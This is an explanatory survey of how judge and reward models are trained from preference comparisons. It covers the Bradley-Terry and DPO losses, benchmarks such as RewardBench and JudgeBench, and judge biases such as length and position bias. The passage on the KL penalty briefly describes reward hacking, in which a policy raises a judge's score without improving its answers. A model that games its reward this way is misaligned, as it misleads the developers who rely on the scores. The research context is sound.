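# Training judge models from preferences: methods and unsolved problems

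## What is a judge model and what does it learn from?

A judge model is a language model trained to evaluate other models' answers. It reads a question and an answer and outputs a score, or it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People do this too, but they are too slow and expensive to assess most of what a model writes during training and testing. Other names for judge models include reward model, verifier and LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Most judge models learn from comparisons in which a person or another model has marked the better of two answers.

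*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a publicly available judge scored a wrong answer above a correct one. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box. The correct answer says in one sentence that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer says it illustrates quantum entanglement and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The judge gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.66. (The scores have no unit; only the gaps between them matter.) Without its closing clause, the wrong answer differs from the correct one by one word, and it scored 4.47. Liu and colleagues attribute the longer answer's higher score to its length.

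### From a label to a judge

To train a judge on the two cat answers, a developer first needs someone to choose between them. That choice is recorded as a preference label, which contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Many labels include more information. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 pairs of answers with human labels, covering general questions, science and engineering, programming, and 13 languages other than English. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. Each chose a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained it in a sentence or two, called a rationale. They could search the internet but not consult a language model.

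The team then kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded any pair where those three differed by more than two points. The label was the rounded average of the three ratings, and the team left pairs labeled zero out of judge training. An annotator who looked up entanglement would presumably rate the cat pair −2 or −3 and write that the second answer names the wrong phenomenon.

Labels can also come from another language model. This saves most of the cost of annotation, but Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the labels reflect the labelling model's biases.

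The simplest judge to train on such data is a scalar reward model, which gives an answer a single numerical score without an explanation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built theirs by removing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, and training the rest to output a score. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, usually using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred over the other.

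This procedure uses only which answer won, not why. A judge can fit the label in the cat example by detecting the physics error or by scoring short answers higher. If the longer answer wins in most of the other pairs, the judge may instead learn to favour longer answers, and then it will get the cat example wrong.

A generative judge writes an assessment before it gives a verdict or a score. On the cat pair, it might write that the thought experiment concerns superposition, note that the second answer contradicts this, and then output its choice. Generating the assessment takes time and computing power, but a person can read it.

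Judges also differ in how many answers they consider at once. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), calls judging pointwise when the judge considers one answer alone and pairwise when it compares two. Scalar reward models are normally pointwise, while generative judges can be either. Both kinds of judge can learn from pairwise labels. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a pointwise generative judge by having it score the two answers in a pair separately, from 0 to 10, and rewarding it when it gave the higher score to the answer labelled as better.

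### Why people compare answers, and why a program often cannot

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing the result of a calculation with a stored solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that such checkers give a clear pass or fail without costly and noisy human opinion, but need a correct answer or an exact specification. Wang and colleagues observe that an engaging story has neither, since its quality lies in things like creativity, pace and plot.

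Many requests are of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues counted about 57% of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's early models as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. These figures date from 2022 and cover only one company's customers, so they are a rough guide at best.

Checkers also make mistakes on the tasks they are meant for. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that automatic checks of exam questions marked some correct solutions as wrong because of minor formatting issues. They had a language model check the solutions again and discarded the cases where the two methods disagreed.

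When people must judge the answers, developers mostly ask them to compare answers rather than score each one out of ten. Whitehouse and colleagues call comparisons significantly easier to obtain. Scores are only useful if annotators share a scale, and two careful readers may well agree on which answer is better but disagree about what deserves a seven.

The HelpSteer3-Preference data contain a possible case of this. Annotators from one company mostly gave ratings near −2 or +2, while those from a second company, who handled the multilingual prompts, stayed closer to the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their staff differently, but add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike. If the difference comes from training, a +2 from one company and a +1 from the other can express the same opinion, though the plus sign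 means the same in both.

One drawback of comparison is that the label does not show when both answers are bad, because one is still marked as better. Wang and colleagues let annotators declare that neither answer was valid, and removed every pair for which anyone did so.

### Three uses of a judge

The most demanding use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model that writes the answers is called the policy. Its training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, the judge assigns each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

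Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Their loop has three steps:

1. Collect summaries from the current policy and other sources, and have people choose the better one in each pair.
2. Train a scalar reward model on those choices.
3. Train the policy to raise the reward model's score, then return to the first step with fresh summaries.

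People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the loop to instructions of all kinds. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt instead of choosing between two, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

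The judge in this loop scores answers that no person has read. If the policy happens to produce the wordy entanglement answer and the judge returns 4.66, training makes that answer more likely. Both teams therefore subtracted a penalty from the score. In the notation of Stiennon and colleagues, slightly simplified, the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

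Here r is the judge's score, π(y|x) is the probability the policy now assigns to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it assigned after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely, its log ratio is about 2.3. The average log ratio over the answers the policy now writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and is zero when nothing has changed.

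Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of answers and keeps its answers similar to those the judge was trained on. The judge's scores are less reliable for answers unlike its training data, and the policy may raise those scores without improving its answers in the intended way, which is known as reward hacking.

A judge can also improve answers without any training of the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Each question therefore takes n answers' worth of computing. Selection shifts the distribution of answers, as training does, and Stiennon and colleagues give the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for 4 answers and 2.5 for 32. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues,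 2024) notes that choosing among 32 answers moves the distribution about as far as typical reinforcement learning does, so it can put a judge under similar pressure with little computing.

The last use is evaluating finished models. Both OpenAI teams relied on human labellers for this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) examined language models as a replacement and named two benefits, scalability and the ability to explain verdicts. Evaluation doesn't change the policy, but a company may use the result to decide which model to release. If a developer trains and evaluates a model with the same judge, any fault that the judge rewarded in training will also score well in the evaluation.

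### Position bias and both-order accuracy

The order in which a pairwise judge reads two answers can change its verdict. This is called position bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested for it by using the same model to generate two similar answers to each question. All the judges tested, which were leading models of 2023, showed strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer.

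The usual precaution is to present each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and to count the judge as correct only if it picks the better answer both times. The share of pairs that pass is the both-order accuracy, or "position-consistent accuracy" in the wording of Whitehouse and colleagues. This is a stricter test, and it changes what counts as chance. A judge that flips a coin at every presentation is right half the time in one order, but right in both orders only ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time. Other simple strategies come out differently (the one-order figures assume that the better answer comes first in half of the pairs):

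| How the judge decides | Accuracy in one order | Both-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin at each presentation | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer, where length is unrelated to quality | 50% | 50% |
| Recognises the better answer in 40% of pairs, flips a coin on the rest | 70% | 55% |

This distinction affects how to read published scores. Tan and colleagues test judges with the answers in both orders, and they described GPT-4o's score of 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than random guessing. That comparison suits a judge whose choices are arbitrary but stable, like the one that always picks the longer answer. A judge that flipped a coin at each presentation would score only about 25%. PandaLM, one of the older judges in the same test, scored 13%, which is worse than coin-flipping and suggests that its verdicts followed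 position or ended in ties.

Pointwise judges avoid the problem because they score each answer separately. A scalar reward model has the same accuracy under either rule, and its chance accuracy is 50% under both.

### The main benchmarks

Researchers compare judges on fixed sets of answers whose ranking is already known, and five of these sets appear throughout the literature. *RewardBench*, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), has 2,985 prompts on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Both answers are written in three styles, from concise to long and formatted, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and in each pair the same model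 wrote both the correct answer and the wrong one. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, includes 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. It also includes 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all checked for correctness by a program. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in five of them the judge must find the one good answer among four.

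Percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Whitehouse and colleagues follow common practice in reporting one-order accuracy for RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, and both-order accuracy for JudgeBench. The small model they started from, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 69.5% on RewardBench and 32.3% on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has harder questions, but part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, because a judge that guesses at random gets 25% under both-order scoring and 50% under one-order scoring. Random guessing also gets 25% in the domains of RewardBench 2 where the judge chooses among four answers.

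## How does a model learn a score from comparisons?

Preference labels compare two answers, but a scalar reward model must score each answer separately. The usual way to learn scores from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank items compared in pairs. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula.

### From strengths to a training loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength p. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network can output negative numbers too, so developers write each strength as p = exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives

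P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value near 1. If the judge that preferred the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat follows this formula, its gap of 0.18 gives that answer only a 54% probability of being preferred.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, shows, this is the same as minimising the average of the following loss over all labelled pairs:

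loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4, and the annotator chose A. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that choice is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37.

The gradient of the loss determines how training changes the scores. For each score, its size is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the labelled winner. Here that is 0.31, and the training step pushes A's score up and B's score down. At P = 0.99 the size would be only 0.01, so pairs the model already gets right by a wide gap barely change the model.

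If someone recorded the label backwards, the labelled winner is B, which the model gave a probability of 0.31. The loss rises to 1.17, and the gradient on the score gap has a size of 0.69 in the wrong direction. The more confident the model is in the correct answer, the more a reversed label outweighs a correct one. At a score gap of 5, the gradient has a size of 0.007 for a correct label and 0.993 for a reversed one, so a few wrong labels can cancel the effect of many correct ones.

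When annotators disagree about a pair, the score gap that minimizes the training loss depends on how they split. If 70% of them prefer A, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.7, which means scoring A above B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap therefore estimates the log odds that a labeller will prefer A, as Ouyang and colleagues describe it.

### The network that produces the score

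A language model turns text into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). A scalar reward model replaces that layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number, the score. In an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the new layer multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. It normally uses the hidden state at the final token, because that is the only one computed from the whole answer.

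According to the textbook, developers usually train on the data only once, since repetition leads to overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that a judge trained on shuffled comparisons overfitted even in a single pass, because with up to nine ranked answers per prompt, one answer could appear in eight comparisons. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together. This also took less computation, because the network had to process each of the nine answers only once to supply all 36 comparisons.

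### Scores are not comparable across prompts

Take a trained judge r and add to its scores a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt x, perhaps +10 for one question and −10 for another. Call the new judge r′. For any labelled pair,

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected) = r(x, chosen) + c(x) − r(x, rejected) − c(x) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves it unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The training data therefore cannot determine these constants, and a score of 8 on one question and 3 on another does not show that the first answer is better. Using the same network weights for every prompt probably keeps the constants from varying wildly, but the loss does not control them.

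The offset c(x) doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which compares answers to one prompt. Nor does it affect GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that cancels c(x) by subtracting the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. It matters when a developer applies one cut-off to all prompts, for example by keeping every answer that scores above 5 as training data. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their judge's scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero, but this shifts every score by the same amount, so the differences in c(x) between prompts remain.

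### Why one score cannot represent a cycle

Suppose three annotators rank three answers. The first cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The second prefers brevity and ranks them B, C, A. The third judges by tone and ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. In the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B more than half the time only if r(A) > r(B), so the cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair.

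The formula also constrains preferences even when they do not form a cycle. If A beats B with probability 0.69 and B beats C with probability 0.69, each score gap is 0.8, so the gap between A and C is 1.6 and A must beat C with probability 0.83. Annotators may well prefer A to C at a different rate, for instance because A and C differ in a way that neither differs from B.

### Margins and separate attributes

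The basic loss treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, used a version that subtracts a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

If annotators rated the chosen answer 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin can be 3. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.8, this margin raises the loss from 0.37 to 2.31 and the force from 0.31 to 0.90, so training keeps pushing strongly until the gap is well above 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its improvements diminished at larger scale. The textbook reports that no modification of the loss has become standard.

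A single score also doesn't show which qualities raised it. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a judge called ArmoRM that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained it on absolute ratings by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Absolute ratings keep information that comparisons discard, because a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 yields the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

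ArmoRM combines the ratings into one number to rank answers. A small extra network reads the prompt and assigns each rating a weight, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so ArmoRM first subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each, chosen so that the adjusted rating has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the average effect of length on that dataset, but an individual long answer can still gain from its length.

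ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, up from 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry judge it was built on. The gain was largest on difficult chat (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while ordinary chat fell slightly. The extra training took little compute because the team left the underlying network unchanged and trained only the new parts. However, it used additional datasets, which may explain some of the improvement.

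A raw score means little outside the judge that produced it. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for inspecting reward models, measured typical score gaps between good and bad answers of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for a judge from Skywork. ArmoRM's training multiplies the final score by a learned factor, initially 100, before applying the logistic function, which probably explains most of the difference.

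### Ties and cycles

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, and developers commonly leave tied pairs out of training. A standard extension subtracts a threshold t from the winner's score gap. The probability that A wins becomes σ(r(A) − r(B) − t), the probability that B wins becomes σ(r(B) − r(A) − t), and the remaining probability is assigned to a tie. If A scores 0.8 higher than B and t is 0.5, A wins 57% of the time, B wins 21%, and 21% are ties. Training on a tie then pulls the two scores together, so the model can learn from pairs that the basic method would leave out.

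Cycles need a larger change. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), represents each answer as a vector v instead of a single score and compares two answers with

s(A, B) = v(A)ᵀ W v(B)

where W is a matrix that makes s(B, A) = −s(A, B). The probability that A wins is σ(s(A, B)). In two dimensions, with vectors of length one, W can be chosen so that s is the sine of the angle from A to B. Place three answers at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle, and each beats the next with probability σ(0.87) = 0.70, which is a cycle. On datasets of cyclic preferences, this model reached near-perfect accuracy. A Bradley-Terry judge can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right.

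The flexibility has a cost, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identified. Add a fourth answer that is plainly better than the other three. The three vectors on the circle sum to zero, so the fourth answer's comparisons with them also sum to zero and cannot all be positive. More dimensions solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their own model adds the two approaches together:

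s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + v(A)ᵀ W v(B)

The fourth answer can now win through a high r while the other three still beat each other in a cycle. On RewardBench 2, this improved a small judge by 1.23%. The gain is modest, but the benchmark is poorly suited to showing a larger one because most of its questions have one right answer and so don't produce cycles. Huang and colleagues also report better results in the Ties domain, where several answers are equally good, although their training objective doesn't include ties as an outcome.

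Such a judge takes more work to use in reinforcement learning because its cyclic part assigns no value to an answer on its own. Huang and colleagues therefore use a game-theoretic method in which the policy learns to produce answers that win comparisons against its own earlier outputs.

### Better data with the same loss

The largest reported improvement to scalar judges did not change the loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 judges on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Among judges derived from one 27-billion-parameter model, every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original. They concluded that the data were the main limitation and collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources.

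They cleaned the pairs in two stages. The first had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. Human annotators check a set of pairs, using search engines and other tools, and make the final decision themselves.
2. Language models label a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.
3. The team trains a Bradley-Terry judge on the labels from the language models and tests it on the human ones.
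4. A search finds new pairs that resemble the judge's mistakes, and these go into the next round.

The second stage needed no people. The team kept a pair if its original label agreed with a judge trained only on human-checked data and with either the language models or the best judge from the first stage. About 26 million pairs remained.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks. Skywork's previous judge of that size averaged 69.1%, and the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs brought no improvement over the starting judge, so quantity alone did not produce the gain. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points and filtering by people added 2.3. Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of the discarded pairs and added them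 to the training data, which raised the average to 88.6%. Many of the original labels must therefore have been wrong and would have pushed the scores in the wrong direction.

Cleaner labels do not fix every weakness. The same 8-billion-parameter judge had a higher average across the six domains of RewardBench 2 than a judge that works from written criteria, but it scored lower in the Ties domain, with 81.2 against 90.6.

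### Scalar and generative judges in 2026

A scalar judge needs only one pass through the network per answer. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this takes considerably less computation than generating text, because a language model needs another pass for each token it writes. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one 32-billion-parameter generative judge writes about 900 tokens per verdict on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench.

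Their own judge can either answer in one token or write a reflection first, so comparing the two modes shows what the writing contributes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built a similar judge, F/S-RM, on the same base model as one of the Skywork judges. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
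| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 (scalar) | 8 billion | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 89.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 (scalar) | 8 billion | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| F/S-RM on Qwen3, always reasoning | 8 billion | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| CAMEL on Qwen3, one token | 14 billion | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| CAMEL on Qwen3, always reflecting | 14 billion | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Writing out reasoning first helps CAMEL most on the two harder benchmarks. F/S-RM roughly matches the scalar judge on the same base model after training on 20,000 examples instead of 26 million pairs, so written reasoning seems to make up for a lot of data. The most accurate judge in the table is still a scalar one. Both papers describe their results as state of the art, but neither compares them with the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Large reasoning models can do better still on hard questions. Liu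 and colleagues measured 86.2% on JudgeBench for o3-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, at its highest effort setting.

Both kinds of judge do worse on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Zhou and Li wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each call for one of the styles. The best of the 24 judges they tested, the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the right answer in 70.0% of pairs. The Llama version, far ahead in the table above, scored 68.0%, so its lead does not carry over to every kind of preference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model used as a generative judge, scored between 43.8% and 66.8%, depending on the scoring method. Zhou and Li also reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether each judge would still rank the four answers in the same order. Scalar judges tended to combine accuracy and consistency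 better than generative judges, which showed a clearer trade-off between the two.

A generative judge's accuracy can also fail to help when the judge is used to train a policy. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one judge of each kind from the same 3-billion-parameter base model on the same labels. The generative judge was clearly better at ranking answers, but its advantage largely disappeared in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, usually the probability the judge assigns to its verdict. After the judge has written out its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so a narrow win and a decisive one get nearly the same reward.

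Wang and colleagues instead had the judge compare a policy's answers with each other and rewarded each answer for the number of comparisons it won. The method raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, from 35.8% to 41.3%. It also multiplied the number of judgments needed per prompt, and some verdicts formed cycles, which the team had to break before ranking the answers.

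## How are judges trained on pairs of good and bad judgments?

A preference label indicates which of two scores a scalar reward model should make higher, but most labels include no written judgment for a generative judge to learn from. The first trained judges learned to imitate judgments written by a stronger model. Since about 2024, many developers have instead collected pairs of good and bad judgments of the same two answers and trained the judge to prefer the good ones. A judgment usually counts as good if it picks the answer that the preference label favors.

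### Imitating a stronger judge

Prometheus (2023) and Prometheus 2 (2024) are well-known judges of the earlier type. Developers of such judges prompted GPT-4 for written assessments and trained a smaller model to reproduce them through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*. Prometheus 2 can judge pointwise and pairwise. Its developers trained a separate model for each format and then merged the two, according to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026).

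Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, describe a refinement that uses preference labels. The developer samples several judgments from the stronger model, called the teacher, and keeps only those whose verdict matches the label. In either version the training loss is

loss = −log π(j|x)

Here x is the prompt (the instructions, the question and both answers), j is the judgment to copy, and π(j|x) is the probability that the judge being trained assigns to the whole text of j.

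This loss is summed over every token in the judgment, so the verdict has little effect on it. For the two answers about Schrödinger's cat, a good judgment might read "Answer 2 confuses superposition with entanglement, so answer 1 is better." If the answers are swapped, the good judgment is the same sentence with the numbers exchanged, and a model can copy nearly all of it without learning to find the error. If a judgment has 150 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, the total loss is 75. A judge that gives each answer a 50% chance of being better has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on the verdict token, which is less than 1% of the total.

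SFT also trains the model only on good examples. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that bad outputs can become more likely than good ones during SFT. The problem may be worst on hard questions, because the JudgeLRM paper found that SFT helped judges less in domains that demand more reasoning.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a good judgment j⁺ and a bad judgment j⁻ for the same prompt. Its inventors designed it in 2023 for training policies on pairs of answers, and the formula stays the same when judgments replace the answers:

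loss = −log σ(β [log (π(j⁺|x) / π₀(j⁺|x)) − log (π(j⁻|x) / π₀(j⁻|x))])

The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the judge from before DPO training. Each log ratio measures how much more or less likely a judgment has become since then. The factor β scales the difference between the two ratios, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

In fact this is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log (π/π₀) in place of the score. The substitution comes from the reward with a KL penalty that developers use in reinforcement learning. The model that maximises a reward r under that penalty satisfies

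r(x, j) = β log (π(j|x) / π₀(j|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is again a constant for each prompt and cancels in the comparison. DPO can thus train the judge directly, without a separate reward model to score its judgments.

Two recent judge-training papers, *Judging the Justification* (2026) and *JURIST* (2026), use β = 0.1. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the good judgment by 2 relative to the reference model, making it about 7 times as likely, and lowered that of the bad judgment by 3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log ratios are zero.

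The loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios. If the good judgment's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the bad one's by 6, the loss would still be 0.47, even though the judge would be less likely to write the good judgment. According to *ChainPrune* (2026), losses of this kind often move both probabilities up or down together. Developers therefore commonly add the SFT loss on the good judgment, which rises whenever that judgment becomes less likely.

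It is unclear how much the extra SFT loss helps. When Ye and colleagues trained their judge, Con-J, without it, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.3% on mathematics and barely changed on creative writing and code. But they had given the loss a weight of only one millionth, which should hardly affect training, so the difference may partly reflect variation between training runs.

A lower β lets the judge move further from the reference model, because a margin of 0.5 requires a gap of 5 between the log ratios at β = 0.1 and a gap of 50 at β = 0.01. Wang and colleagues used this to specialise a general judge in evaluating answers based on supplied documents. They trained it on 12,500 new pairs, and the lowest β they tried, 0.01, gave the best score on a benchmark for such answers (55.6%) with little loss of general accuracy.

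### Where the good and bad judgments come from

Con-J learns from judgments written by its own starting model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For each labelled pair of answers, Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgments and sorted them into good and bad by whether the verdict matched the human label. They also counted a judgment as bad if it gave no clear verdict, including when it ran past the length limit. They found that without this rule, the judge's outputs kept getting longer during training.

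Often all eight judgments favoured the same answer, so there was no good and bad judgment to pair. Ye and colleagues therefore prompted the model twice more, telling it first that the better answer was better and then that the worse answer was better, and asked for a rationale each time. This guaranteed at least one pair per label. Without these hints, accuracy dropped from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing and from 85.0% to 77.4% on mathematics.

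Sorting judgments by whether the verdict is correct lets poor rationales into the good set, particularly when the model was given the verdict before it wrote the rationale. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of rationale quality on mathematics problems. They had GPT-4o rate the rationales of good judgments, then trained one judge on 3,181 examples with top-rated rationales and another on the same number with lower-rated ones. The first judge reached 67.6% accuracy and the second 64.3%, so better rationales in the training data also improved the verdicts.

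Wang and colleagues sampled 20 judgments per prompt from a teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and again sorted them by the label. The resulting 680,000 pairs cover pairwise comparison, scoring a single answer, and yes-or-no questions about an answer. The team used these pairs to train SFR-Judge, a family of judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built each pair by treating a stronger teacher's judgment as good and a judgment from the judge in training or a weaker judge as bad. This exposes the judge to its own mistakes, but it also presents any bias in the teacher's judgment as an example to follow.

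An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests a drawback of taking good and bad judgments from different models. They trained one 8-billion-parameter judge on good and bad judgments from the same 70-billion-parameter teacher, and another on pairs whose bad judgments came from an 8-billion-parameter model instead. The first judge averaged 78.8% accuracy on pairwise benchmarks and gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for 85.9% of pairs. The second judge's figures were 77.6% and 80.7%. A likely reason is that a judge can tell a strong model's writing from a weak one's by style, and so lower the loss without learning much about the answers. The experiment did not test pairs like those in FairJudge, where the bad judgment can come from the judge itself.

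### What the two judgments differ in

Wang and colleagues built three types of pair to teach different parts of the task:

- **Critique pairs**, 70% of the data, contain a full written assessment and a verdict on each side.
- **Verdict pairs**, 15%, are critique pairs with the assessments deleted, so the loss acts only on the verdict.
- **Deduction pairs**, 15%, reverse the task. The judge receives a correct judgment and has to reconstruct the answers it describes. The real answers are the good example and a weaker model's attempt is the bad one.

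The verdict pairs were the more important of the two additions. When the 8-billion-parameter judge was trained without them, its average on seven pairwise benchmarks fell from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though it still wrote assessments during the test. This fits the concern that a long text dilutes the training signal for the few words that decide the verdict. Removing the deduction pairs lowered the average by only 0.6 points and slightly improved the scoring of single answers.

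The pairs in FairJudge target bias. Yang and colleagues changed the order, length or format of the answers while keeping their meaning. The good judgment follows the written criteria despite the change, and the bad one is influenced by it.

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) split each judgment into a plan, its execution and a verdict. Their judge, EvalPlanner, writes the plan from the question alone. If the question asks for a restaurant's name and type, the plan may be to check that the answer includes both, that they match the source text and that the answer adds nothing else. The judge then applies these steps to the two answers.

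They made the training answers synthetically. For general requests, the worse answer was a response to a slightly altered version of the question. For mathematics, it was a solution with the wrong result. Training had three steps:

1. Sample 5 plans per question and 8 executions of each, 4 in each order of the answers. Fine-tune the starting model on one correct judgment per question.
2. Apply DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect judgments, using 5,000 questions.
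3. Have the improved judge write new judgments for about 17,000 other questions, and apply DPO again.

Saha and colleagues describe this as optimising both plans and executions, but the pairs they define share a plan and differ only in its execution. The plan's log ratio is therefore the same for both judgments and cancels in the DPO loss, so these pairs train the execution directly and the plan at most indirectly. The SFT step does favour plans that led to a correct verdict.

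### How much the pairs add to imitation

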